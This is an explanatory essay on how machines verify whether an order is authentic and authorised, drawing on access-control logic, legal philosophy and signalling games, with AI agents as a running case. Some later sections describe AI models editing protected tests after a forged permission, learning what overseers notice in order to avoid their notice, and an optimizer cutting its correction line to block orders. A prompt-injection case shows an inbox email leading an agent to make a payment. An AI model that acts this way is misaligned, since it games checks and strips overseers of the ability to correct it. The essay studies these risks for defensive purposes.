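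Staff discovered the deception by asking questions and checking their equipment. When the control centre contacted the sender, he said he was at the Zuoying depot and had accidentally pressed the button with the radio in his pocket. But the alarm had come from the Taichung section of the line. The handset it identified was in a locker at the Liujia depot, and the employee responsible for it was on leave. After confirming that all its handsets were in place, the company went to the police on 6 April.

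The place the alarm was transmitted from made the sender's story suspicious, but it couldn't show whose radio he was using. The transport minister said officials had at first suspected that someone had stolen a company radio. A stolen radio could have sent the same alarm from the same place, and the difference would have been that a radio was missing from the locker.

The company has since recalled all its handsets and given them new, random identity numbers, according to 聯合新聞網's *無線電盜接案 高鐵增設監控巡檢機制、系統身分加密驗證*. The system now also looks for one identity number registering in two places within a short time. The Bank of Portugal found Reis's notes similarly, by looking for pairs with the same serial number. But a search for duplicates finds nothing if the genuine handset is switched off. In September the company was also adding an encrypted identity check. If that check makes each radio prove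 that it holds a secret key, an outsider will need more than a valid identity number, although anyone who picks up a working handset may still pass.

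## Checking that the sender was entitled to give the order

A matching signature shows which key produced an order, but the key's holder may have no right to give it. Computers usually look up whether the holder has that right. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the standard arrangement. A *principal*, which may be a person, a machine or a key, requests an operation on some object. A program called a reference monitor identifies the principal (authentication), then checks an *access control list* to see whether that principal is allowed to perform the operation (authorization). The plant's list might contain the entry "engineer: set output".

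### "Go to 60", line by line

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues express this arrangement in a formal logic in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*. In their notation, *K says s* means that the statement s arrived under the key K. *K speaks for A* means that whenever K says something, the receiver can treat A as saying it too. *A controls s* is shorthand for "if A says s, then s", which expresses trust in A about s.

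An order is neither true nor false, so Lampson and colleagues treat the order "read this file" as the claim that reading it would be a good thing. Let s be the claim that going to 60 would be a good thing. Let A be the engineer, K her key, and C the key of the company's security office, which issues certificates identifying each key's owner. The controller can then derive s in seven lines.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
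|---|---|---|
| 1 | K says s | The signature on the order matches K |
| 2 | C says (K speaks for A) | The signature on the certificate matches C |
| 3 | C speaks for A | Premise, entered when the company installed the controller |
| 4 | K speaks for A | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A says s | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | A controls s | Premise, entered on the access control list |
| 7 | s | Lines 5 and 6 |

Line 4 uses what Lampson and colleagues call the handoff rule, which lets anyone who speaks for A appoint someone else to speak for A. The rule gives the security office a lot of power, because the office could certify one of its own keys as the engineer's and then give any order she can give.

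Cryptography supplies lines 1 and 2, but people have to supply lines 3 and 6. Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* has a similar example about deleting a file, which also assumes that B "controls" the deletion.

No derivation can reach s without line 6. Abadi mentions a standard way to interpret the logic, in which each principal has links from one possible world to others. "A says s" is true in a world if s is true in every world that A's links lead to from there. Imagine two worlds, where going to 60 is a bad idea in the first and a good idea in the second, and the links of A, K and C all lead only to the second. In the first world, lines 1 to 5 are true but s is false, so lines 1 to 5 don't imply s. A stronger signature wouldn't change that, because it would only make line 1 more certain.

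The same derivation works for a thief who has the engineer's key. Lampson and colleagues point out that "A says s" means only that the receiver can proceed as though A had uttered s, whether or not she did. Line 4 is then unreliable, but the controller still holds a certificate for it.

If the company dismisses the engineer at noon, somebody has to delete line 6. It is often easier to list the job instead of the person. The entry "plant engineer controls s" then stays permanently, and the security office certifies who speaks for the plant engineer. The list also needs protection. Abadi and colleagues note that one list may govern changes to another, and perhaps changes to itself, though their logic doesn't model this. However many lists the company adds, somebody has to type in the entries on the first one without another list to authorize them.

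### Scope, lifetime and delegation

Line 6 can be as narrow as the company wants. If the list allows the engineer to choose any level from 50 to 100, her order for 60 passes and her order for 20 fails, although both signatures are valid.

Suppose she lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks using other software, adjust the output while she is in a meeting. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives conditions that keep such an agent from acquiring more power than she has. Where p is her own grant and c is the grant she passes on,

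Perm(c) ⊆ Perm(p)
Scope(c) ⊆ Scope(p)
Budget(c) ≤ Remaining budget(p)
End(c) ≤ End(p).

If she may make ten changes between 50 and 100 before 18:00, she can allow the agent four changes between 60 and 80 before 16:00. If the agent then hands work to two other agents at once, it can allow them no more than four changes in total.

Checking that the range 60 to 80 lies within 50 to 100 takes only arithmetic. Most permissions are harder to compare, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* leaves each system's designers to define when one scope is narrower than another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, add that a user who writes "triage these tickets" has given the agent a goal but no limits that a machine could check. Each agent in a chain may also pass on only part of the original instruction. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026),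 in *AI Identity*, found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegations.

Time limits reduce the harm from permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, a conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise, and certificates for handing authority from one program to another typically lasted about 30 minutes. If the engineer's certificate dates from 11:50 and the company dismisses her at noon, a controller that relies on the certificate alone will obey her until 12:20. *VERA* (2026) suggests estimating the number of operations that may slip through in this way as

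v × (TTL + δ),

where v is the number of operations per hour, TTL is the lifetime of a permission and δ is the time that news of a withdrawal takes to arrive. With 6 orders an hour, a lifetime of 30 minutes and a delay of 10 minutes, that is 6 × (1/2 + 1/6) = 4 orders.

Shorter lifetimes would lower this number, but whoever renews the certificates would have to be online almost constantly, exposed to intruders. Lampson and colleagues therefore have an offline authority issue a long-lived certificate and an online server countersign it for a short period. The controller requires both. An intruder who takes over the online server can keep a dismissed engineer's certificate valid but can't certify a new key.

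### Orders already on their way

Withdrawing a permission may also fail to stop orders that other machines have already accepted. Suppose that at 11:00 the engineer schedules the output to drop to 60 at 18:00, and a timer on the valve stores the instruction. The company dismisses her at noon and cancels her certificate. At 18:00 the output drops anyway, because the timer doesn't check the certificate again.

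Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, study this problem in AI agents that leave tasks running on other companies' computers. Even after an agent's owner has received confirmation that a task is cancelled, revoked its credential and seen the local program exit, a message already in a remote queue can still cause a payment or a deletion. They propose installing a block at the last point that can still refuse the action, and accounting for every message in transit. In their tests, a scheduled action went through in three runs that only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source, but not in two runs that withdrew the authority and also installed the block.

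The opposite mistake is to cancel too much. If the deputy engineer had separately approved the drop to 60, the dismissal would not be a reason to stop it. Zhu and Wang's method lets such work continue, as long as the system explicitly reassigns it to the remaining source of authority.

Even if nobody else approved the drop, it isn't obvious that it should lapse. The engineer was entitled to give the order at 11:00, and companies don't usually void everything a manager decided before leaving. Someone has to choose whether such an order lapses or stands, and the timer can follow either policy.

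### Verified origin without permission

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and documents while it works, and any of them may contain instructions. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider gets a program to misuse authority it really has.

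Authentication works throughout this example. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Fernández-Fernández (2026) argues that authentication or delegation may be necessary for authorization, but neither is sufficient. He proposes a cryptographic proof that a particular request, from a particular agent in a particular context, satisfies the policy in force. Such a proof would cover more than a signature does, though people would still have to write the policy.

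*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information from permission. A document may give an agent facts for a report, and a trusted directory may help it find the right recipient, but neither can approve sending the report to anyone else. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard program built on this principle. The program records who issued each permission, who holds it, what it covers and when it ends. It treats a permission as invalid if the supposed issuer comes from a web page or a tool's output. The guard reduced the success rate of 91 attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. Putting the policy in the agent's instructions without the guard helped only modestly.

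*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) separates origin from permission. In its simulated relief operation, agents receive notices that change their goal. One field records whether the notice's origin is verified, and another whether its issuer may change the goal. In the experiments, however, the genuine notices had both a verified origin and an authorized issuer, and the forged ones had neither. The results therefore don't show what an agent would do with a notice from a verified colleague who has no right to change the goal, such as the engineer at one minute past noon.

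### Two approvals out of three

A company can make a stolen key less useful by requiring more than one key. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, "A and B" is a principal that says s only if both A and B say it, so the company can put the pair on its list without trusting either person alone. With C now standing for a third key holder, a two-of-three rule needs three entries on the list: "A and B control s", "A and C control s", and "B and C control s".

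Suppose that thieves obtain each key independently with probability p = 1%. They need at least two, so the chance that an illegitimate order passes is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03%.

If each holder is independently absent with probability q = 5%, a legitimate order fails when at least two are away:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 ≈ 0.7%.

Both figures are better than those for a single key holder. Other rules improve one figure at the expense of the other.

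| Approvals needed | Illegitimate order passes | Legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 14% |

These figures depend on independence. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that one criminal gang threatens all three holders at once. The chance that an illegitimate order passes under the two-of-three rule is then

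0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.53%,

almost 18 times as high as before. Requiring all three signatures would leave it at about 0.5%, and so would recruiting ten more holders if the gang could reach them too. A break-in at a server that stores every key would have the same effect, as would a false report that persuades all the holders to sign in good faith.

Joint approval also complicates revocation. If A approves the 60 at 11:55 and loses her job at noon, and B approves at 12:05, the company needs a rule for whether the order has two approvals or one. *VERA* covers only systems in which any one valid chain of delegation is enough, and leaves rules such as two-of-three to other work.

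### Hart and Raz on tests that ignore merit

The authority of an access list can rest on entries that somebody typed in, and Hart thought that law has a similar foundation. A local parking rule in England is valid because an Act of Parliament allows councils to make such rules, and the Act is valid because Parliament passed it and the monarch assented. Enactment by Parliament is the final test, since no further law makes Parliament's enactments law. Hart called this final test the *rule of recognition*, and held that it exists because officials use it and accept it as a common standard. *H.L.A. Hart's secondary rules* begins to test whether British institutions really work that way.

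In his chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart contrasts two ways of talking about such a rule. A judge who says "It is the law that..." is using it, while a foreign observer who says "In England they recognize as law..." is reporting that other people use it, and needn't accept it. A controller with an access list can apply the judges' test without accepting the rule, much as a ticket barrier applies the railway's. On Hart's view, line 6 doesn't have to be provable, but it does have to match what the people in charge accept. It can stop matching if, for example, another company buys the plant and nobody updates the list.

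Joseph Raz, who studied under Hart, explained why a test of this sort should ignore whether an order is wise. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote two of his principles. The first is that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The second is that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act on those reasons better by following its directives than by trying to follow the reasons directly.

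Raz's usual example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator weighs the arguments on each side, and her decision is meant to replace those arguments. If the two had to argue the dispute again to find out what she had decided, her decision would be useless to them. People must therefore be able to identify a directive without reopening the reasons it settles. At the plant, the engineer may have weighed demand, steam pressure and repairs before choosing 60. An operator who had to repeat that work to recognize her order would gain nothing from having an engineer. The operator can use her judgement without repeating it by checking who sent the order and whether it lies within her powers.

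This is a good defence of checking the source of an order, but it does not show that everyone who passes the check has legitimate authority. If the engineer's levels are regularly worse than the ones the operators would have chosen, she fails Raz's second principle even if her signature is valid.

### Dworkin's objection

Ronald Dworkin argued in 1967 that no test based on a rule's source can identify all of the law. He used the example of *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The will met every formal requirement, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The court still refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles bind judges because of their moral weight and their fit with past law, not because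 an official issued them in the right way.

Hart's followers, known as legal positivists, have given two replies. Some say that a rule of recognition can include a moral test if officials accept one. The US Constitution, for instance, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Raz rejected that reply because people would then have to settle moral arguments to find out what the law is. He held instead that the law can direct judges to apply standards that are not part of it, as when a judge in one country has to apply the law of another.

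If validity can depend on a moral test, an access list can't always determine which orders are valid. On Raz's view it could, at least in principle, but judges would sometimes have to set aside a valid order. The poisoner's will would pass a formal check on either view, so somebody needs the power to overrule the check. This is less of a problem for a plant than for a court, because a company can decide that only signed numbers between 50 and 100 count as orders and leave the hard cases to people who can change the list.

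### Thirteen months or thirty-six

Lampson and colleagues mention in a footnote that speaking for the US Congress requires a majority of both houses, obtained by set procedures. They leave such cases out of their system, but American courts have to deal with them.

In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers argued that the Tariff Act of 1890 was void because the text the president signed lacked a section that both houses had passed. The Supreme Court refused to check this claim against the journals of Congress. It held that if the presiding officers of the two houses have signed the final copy, known as the enrolled bill, courts must accept that Congress passed it.

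The rule mattered again in 2006. The Senate had passed a version of the Deficit Reduction Act under which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, would pay rent on certain medical equipment for 13 months. A Senate clerk preparing the text for the House wrote 36 months by mistake, and the House passed that text by 216 votes to 214. A clerk then changed the number back to 13 in the enrolled bill. The presiding officers and President George W. Bush signed it. The consumer group Public Citizen sued because the two houses had never passed the same text. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington applied the 1892 rule and rejected the challenge.

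Nobody had forged anything, and everyone who signed held the right office. The mistake was to assume that both houses have passed any bill these officers sign. Hart's theory leaves it unclear whether the 13-month provision is valid. If American officials ultimately accept whatever the presiding officers attest, it is valid, just as any order with the right key would be valid at a company whose rules made the key sufficient. If they accept only what both houses pass, it is invalid, although no federal court will rule that it is.

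Raz's argument gives the doctrine less support than it might seem to. A court could have compared the House's text with the enrolled bill without forming any opinion on how long Medicare should pay rent. That would have reopened the question of what Congress did, but not its reasons for doing it. The Supreme Court relied on other grounds, which were respect for an equal branch of government and the uncertainty that would follow if a journal entry could invalidate a statute. Some states weigh these concerns differently. In 1980, Kentucky's highest court decided to presume that an enrolled bill is valid but to let challengers rebut the presumption with clear evidence.

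A computer could have caught the mistake and stopped the bill before it reached the president if each house had signed a digest, a short number calculated from the exact text it had passed. The digests for the 13-month and 36-month versions would have differed.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force was training to launch nuclear missiles. Crews learned to compare the code in a launch order with one in a locked safe, and two officers had to turn their keys together. Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, because it held that a launch officer did not need to know this.

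The code and the two keys guard against an impostor and a single rogue officer, but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval. In the logic of access control, the list contains the entry "the president controls s", so an order from a deranged president would pass every line of the derivation.

Hering asked about the president's sanity, which is a different question from whether a launch is wise. But in an underground capsule, the order might be his only evidence. To conclude from it that the president was mad, he would have to decide that no sane president would launch that day, which would mean reconsidering the decision that the order was supposed to settle. A crew that did this every time would do little to deter an attack.

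Raz allowed for some exceptions. He distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, using a long sum as his example. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if the error is tiny. A much larger error may show up only when someone redoes the addition. Authority might reasonably stop at clear mistakes, such as the lye setting of 11,000 parts per million at Oldsmar. A launch order during an international crisis might be a terrible mistake without being a clear one.

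Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare in writing that the president is unable to serve, and the vice president then takes over. The declaration turns a judgement about the president's mind into a signed document that other people can check. But until they sign it, the president's orders remain valid, and an attack may leave only minutes to decide. Requiring a second official to confirm a launch would help if that official was unlikely to share the president's delusion, though it would also give an enemy another person to kill or cut off.

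### Valid or invalid, legitimate or illegitimate

Every combination of validity and legitimacy can occur at the plant. The table assumes that the plant's rules require the engineer to sign each order herself, limit her to levels from 50 to 100, and do not cover threats.

| | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | The engineer signs an order for 60 so that a crew can make repairs. | *Coerced signer:* an intruder threatens the engineer, and she signs the 60. |
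| **Invalid** | *Lost key:* the engineer sends an unsigned 60 to relieve a dangerous pressure. | *Stolen key:* a thief signs the 60. *Beyond her powers:* the engineer signs an order for 20. |

The unsigned order is the most debatable entry, since someone could argue that an engineer who can't sign has no authority until she gets a new key. But her colleagues would probably blame an operator who recognized her voice and still let the pressure build because a signature was missing.

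The controller's check doesn't establish whether an order is valid. The thief's order passes although it is invalid, and the coerced order passes too. The unsigned order fails, although it is the one the company would most want the controller to obey.

Orders beyond the engineer's powers are the easiest to prevent. A controller programmed with her limits can reject every order for 20. It can't do this if the limit depends on her purpose, for example if she may cut output only for safety reasons.

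The company can make stolen keys rarer and less useful with tamper-resistant devices, short-lived certificates and a second approver. If an engineer loses her key, the company can let two colleagues vouch for her and issue a new one. But a thief who fools those colleagues will also get a key, so making recovery easier may help thieves too.

Coercion is harder to handle. Some alarm systems have a duress code, which seems to work normally but secretly calls for help. Requiring approval from a second person in another city also helps, unless the intruder can threaten both people. If the company changed its rules so that threats made an order void, the coerced 60 would become invalid, but the controller would still receive the same signature.

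Extra procedures help least against people who hold their positions rightfully and follow every rule but give an order they should not give. A manager who cuts production of a medicine to raise its price may easily find two colleagues to countersign, since they would profit too. A rule against creating shortages would make the order invalid, but somebody would have to judge why the manager gave it. If the rules themselves are unjust, following them more carefully will not make the order legitimate.

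## Whether the checks can run without representing people

A controller that can't tell a coerced order from a willing one may still suit the builders of a human-ignorant system, because its checks may not require any knowledge of people. That depends on what the controller has to store and compute when an order arrives.

### An inventory for "go to 60"

Suppose the engineer's order consists of the number 8, the level 60 and a tag she computed from both with a shared key. A controller must store five items to apply the checks described so far.

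| Stored item | Example | What the controller does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key | A 128-bit number | Computes the tag for (8, 60) and compares it with the tag received |
| Counter | 7 | Checks that 8 is greater than 7 |
| Limits for this key | 50 and 100 | Checks that 60 lies between them |
| Expiry time | 18:00 | Checks that its clock shows an earlier time |
| Set point | 100 | Changes it to 60 if every check succeeds |

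None of these items refers to a mind. The access list may contain the word "engineer", but the company could replace it with "K17" throughout and the controller would accept and reject the same orders.

A historian who found the controller could still learn something about people from its limits and expiry time, which suggest that somebody trusted the key's holder with part of the range until the evening. But the controller can't use this information to predict what the engineer will notice or approve of, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out the kind of knowledge that would allow such predictions.

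### Three rings on a bus bell

It is less clear that the 60 still means "go down to 60" when the machine that receives it does not recognize anyone's intention. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two ways one thing can mean another. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. At the plant, steam from a relief valve means high pressure in the way that spots mean measles. The 60 is more like the bell, since the engineer may have typed it by mistake.

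Grice explained the second kind of meaning through intentions. Roughly, a person means something by a signal if she intends it to affect an audience by getting the audience to recognize that intention. A policeman who waves at a car to stop it means something by the wave, because the driver stops on recognizing what the policeman wants. If he stops the car by standing in its way, he doesn't mean anything in this sense. By this test, the engineer's 60 is like standing in the road, because she doesn't expect the controller to recognize what she wants, and the output will drop anyway.

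The controller doesn't recognize anyone's intention, and Grice thought that even recognizing an intention might not be enough for meaning. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he hears a certain grunt and recognizes that the speaker wants him to blush. Grice denied that the grunt means anything, because recognizing the intention causes the blush without giving the man a reason to blush.

Traffic lights are an awkward case for Grice's account. He wanted to say that a change to red meant that traffic was to stop, but found it unnatural to say that somebody meant this by the change. He still thought that the meaning involved "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". His defenders could likewise say that the 60 on the set-point line means "go down to 60" because the designers intended the line for orders, even if the controller cannot recognize an intention.

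### How a convention becomes stable

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) used games to analyse signals. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains that in these games the sender can observe the world but not act on it, while the receiver can act but sees only the signal. In Lewis's example, the sexton of a Boston church is to hang one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere is to prepare the defences accordingly. Lewis assumed that both players are rational, want the same outcome, and have common knowledge, meaning that each knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

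In *Signals*, a draft of a book published in 2010, Skyrms (2008) asked whether conventions could arise without rationality or common knowledge. The smallest game has two states, two signals and two acts. Suppose the plant needs full output half the time and repairs the other half. The sender sees which it needs and puts a low or a high voltage on a wire. The receiver then runs the plant at 100 or at 60. Both score 1 if the setting matches the need (100 for full output, 60 for repairs) and 0 otherwise. If the sender always responds differently to the two states, and the receiver to the two signals, each has two possible rules.

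| | R1: low → 100, high → 60 | R2: low → 60, high → 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **S1: full output → low, repairs → high** | 1 | 0 |
| **S2: full output → high, repairs → low** | 0 | 1 |

S1 works perfectly with R1, and S2 with R2. Lewis called such pairs *signalling systems*. A high voltage is no better suited to one meaning than the other, but once both sides use the same system, either side's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it alone changed its rule.

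Skyrms imagined a large population of senders and another of receivers, in which rules that score above average spread. Let p be the share of senders who use S1 and q the share of receivers who use R1. An S1 sender then scores q on average, and an S2 sender scores 1 − q. In Skyrms's model, a rule's share grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the gap between the rule's score and the average score. For this game, that gives

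dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

If p and q both start at 0.6, both rates are positive, so S1 and R1 spread until nearly everyone uses them. If both start at 0.4, the populations end up with S2 and R2. Nothing changes if both are exactly 0.5, but almost any small shift leads to one system or the other. Once one system has spread, a newcomer with the opposite rule scores close to 0, so the convention is stable.

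A single pair of players can also learn a convention by trial and error. The sender has an urn for each state, with one ball marked "low" and one marked "high". The receiver has an urn for each signal, with one ball marked "100" and one marked "60". Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what is written on it and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn. Suppose that the plant needs repairs in the first round, the sender draws "high" and the receiver draws "60". The next time the plant needs repairs, the chance of success is

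(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18 ≈ 61%.

The chance of success when the plant needs full output has dropped from 50% to 5/12, about 42%, because the receiver is now more likely to respond to a high voltage with 60. Such setbacks don't last. According to *Reinforcement learning in signaling games* (2011), Argiento and colleagues showed that players of this kind eventually reach a signalling system, and Skyrms adds that they do so with probability one. Each player's only record is the number of balls in its urns.

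Skyrms concludes that all meaning is natural, and that conventional meaning is the variety that evolution and learning create. Grice objected to causal theories of this sort. People tend to put on tail coats before a dance, and onlookers learn to expect a dance when they see a tail coat, but putting one on doesn't mean "I am going to a dance". Planer and Godfrey-Smith's account suggests a reply. In a signalling system, the sender's rule and the receiver's rule each exist partly because of the other. Tail coats don't fit this description, because people don't usually wear them so that onlookers can work out where they are going.

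A correction is also an order rather than a report, and the two-state game doesn't distinguish orders from reports. A high voltage could equally mean "the plant needs repairs" or "go to 60". In *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, Chen (2025) simulated a larger game in which each message has two parts. In about a third of the simulations that ended in perfect coordination, one part came to show whether the receiver could act on the message alone, as with an order, or had to combine it with something only the receiver could see, as with a report. Very simple learners can therefore treat some signals as orders without any notion of a person who wants something.

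### Rare signals and abused ones

These results show that a machine can use a convention without understanding it, but not that a plant should let its controller learn the convention from experience. Corrections may be too rare for that. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers a game in which one state occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who always acts as if that state holds scores 0.9 without looking at the signal. If senders are signalling at random, a receiver who follows the signals scores only 0.5. A population can therefore settle on ignoring signals. High stakes can make up for rarity. If success in the rare state were worth nine times as much, the two states would count equally. Designers avoid the problem by wiring in the receiver's rule.

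The game also assumes that the sender and receiver want the same outcome, which isn't true when the sender is an intruder. If intruders began sending high voltages when the plant needed full output, a receiver with urns would succeed less often after that signal. Its urns would come to reflect that the signal had become less reliable, but they wouldn't show whether the cause was abuse or honest mistakes.

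Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor have made a related complaint about Lewis's own theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), they think a convention concerns what people should do as well as what they do. Lewis had argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach or distrust someone who defies their expectations. Gilbert replies that this tendency is not enough to make convention normative in itself. Even if Lewis is right, his argument depends on people who form expectations about one another, which the urn players don't do.

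### Where the knowledge of people goes

At the plant, people set up the convention and deal with its abuse. Before the security office enters the engineer's key, it must check that the woman at the desk is the person the company hired. If a caller reports that the directors have dismissed her, the office must decide whether to believe him, because acting on a false report would lock out the right person.

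These decisions become harder if the company itself splits. For example, the directors might fall out over a disputed vote, and each faction might appoint its own engineer and security office. The controller holds one public key for the original office, so it would accept commands from the engineer of whichever faction has the matching private key. If a court ruled for the other faction six months later, the controller would still calculate correctly, but it would go on accepting the losing side's commands until a technician replaced the key. The technician would have to know about the ruling and accept the court's authority.

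On one reading, the machine needs no model of people. It can't use knowledge that exists only in a clerk's head to deceive or persuade anyone. A pocket calculator can add up wages without containing a theory of employment, even though somebody has to decide what each worker earns.

On another reading, the need to represent people has only moved to those who maintain the machine. The controller and the security office together determine whether the plant obeys the right people, and that combined system relies on human judgement just as a plant does when its operators take orders by telephone. An intruder who can't forge a tag can try to fool the clerk. The clerk also has to decide before knowing which orders will come, and so can't judge whether a particular order makes sense.

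The number of decisions also falls. At 6 orders an hour, the engineer sends 52,560 orders a year, and an operator who assessed each one would have to make that many judgements about people. If the office renews her key twice a year, it makes only two such judgements and can spend a week on each, but one mistake can affect about 26,000 orders. Moving the judgement out of the machine therefore makes it harder for the machine to manipulate people, but the plant still depends just as much on someone judging people correctly.

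Maintainers may also have to make far more than two decisions a year. Arbital considers an AI whose human monitors must approve each new subject it models, and notes that this would take a lot of vigilance if the AI proposed a new way of modelling people every second. If each check took a minute, 60 monitors would have to be working at all times.

### What corrections can teach a learner

A controller with a fixed table learns nothing from its orders, but a more capable system might. Suppose the system's output rises above 95 on one day in ten, and 8 of its first 10 corrections arrive on such days. If corrections were unrelated to output, the chance of at least 8 arriving on such days would be about 1 in 2.7 million. The system could infer that something outside it responds to its behaviour.

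The system would not have to infer that whatever responds to its outputs is a person, since a relief valve also responds to what a plant does. But as the system learned which outputs bring corrections, and how quickly, it would come closer to modeling what its overseers notice and tolerate. Such a model could help it avoid their notice even if it had no concept of an overseer.

The channel's capacity limits how much can be learned from it. An order for one of the 51 levels from 50 to 100 carries at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits. If orders arrive every ten minutes on average, their arrival times, measured to the nearest second, can add about 10.7 bits per order. Over 52,560 orders a year, the total is at most about 860,000 bits, or a little over 100 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel. The company could cut this to under 3 kilobytes by sending one of six levels every hour on the hour.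 Urgent stops would add a little to that total because they couldn't wait for the hour.

A narrow channel helps less if the system can learn about people in other ways. Kumar and Garrabrant concede in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even an abstract task such as solving puzzles contains some information about whoever designed the puzzles. The plant's demand figures might likewise reveal when weekends and mealtimes fall.

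Oversight could teach a system much more about people than bare orders do, depending on what the overseers assess. If they assess only results, such as whether a prediction matched a measurement, a computer can often make the comparison, and the feedback may contain little about people. If they also assess how the system reached its results, they have to rely on their own sense of good reasoning, which nobody knows how to write down without reference to people, so their feedback is likely to contain much more about them. The difference should be large for a system that works on physics and small for one that writes advertisements, which has to learn about people anyway.

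Without feedback on its reasoning, a system that discovers how to reason by trial and error may do so in ways its builders can't follow, which would make it harder to check for hidden models of people. This drawback may be acceptable if inspectors find it easier to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people than to tell harmless reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. AI safety researchers disagree about which risk is greater, and so far they have mostly argued the point rather than tested it.

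### A bare claim of permission

Language models already contain a lot of information about people. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested how three of them respond to an unsupported claim of permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash worked as agents on seven software repairs. Each program had a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents' standing instructions forbade them to change the tests. In some runs, the first message included a forged statement that a human in charge had allowed the agent to edit the tests for this task. Zhang counted any edit to a protected test, even if the agent later undid it.

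| Model | Runs with the forged permission | Runs with an edited test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 1 |

In 150 runs without the forged permission, no model edited a test, even when the message described another agent doing so without punishment. All three edits came in the 52 runs that included the forged permission. If it had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of that would be about 1.6%. This is some evidence that the forged permission mattered, though three edits are too few to rank the models.

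Sol made both of its edits in the 7 runs that combined the strictest instructions with a full set of programming tools, and none in 7 runs with the same ban and a more limited set. Gemini made its edit under a less detailed version of the instructions and restored the test on its next turn. Fable rejected the claim because the claim's source could not override the standing instructions, while Gemini often treated it as a security threat. Sol sometimes weighed the claim against the instructions, and in one run it searched the software's public history before deciding.

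The plant controller would have rejected the forged permission in all 52 runs, because the message carried no valid tag. It would also have rejected a genuine permission sent in the same form. The experiment can't show whether the language models would have handled a genuine one better, because every permission in it was forged. An agent that ignored all such messages would have had a perfect record.

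## What an optimizer that knows nothing of people does with a correction channel

The plant controller lowers its set point whenever an order passes its checks, because its designers gave it no other response to a valid order. An *optimizer*, which searches for the actions that score best on its objective, may score higher by preventing valid orders from arriving, even if it can verify them perfectly.

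### Why a verified order may be worth blocking

Suppose an optimizer runs the plant for ten hours and scores one point for each unit it makes, up to 100 units an hour. There is a 50% chance that after the first hour the engineer will send a signed order to go down to 60. If the optimizer starts work at once, leaves the order line alone and obeys any order, its expected score is

100 + 9 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100) = 820.

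If the optimizer spends the first hour cutting the line and then makes 100 units an hour for nine hours, it scores 900, so it cuts the line. More generally, if the order has probability p, leaving the line alone loses 9 × 40 × p = 360p points on average, while cutting it loses 100. Cutting therefore gives the higher expected score whenever p is above about 28%.

Better authentication hardly changes this. It can lower p by blocking forged orders, but a genuine order reduces the score just as much.

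An optimizer that knows nothing about people can still have an incentive to interfere with corrections. It only needs to have learned that a particular pattern on a wire comes before a drop in output, much as it might learn that a cold pipe comes before a blockage. It may be unable to talk the engineer out of sending the order, but it may understand the wiring well enough to keep the order from arriving.

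In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that almost any agent that treats its goal as settled has some reason to make human overrides less likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical of such arguments. He points out that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for people's preferences, could outweigh staying in operation. He also reports that language models that had evaded shutdown in one experiment stopped doing so once researchers explained how to comply or why they wanted the shutdown.

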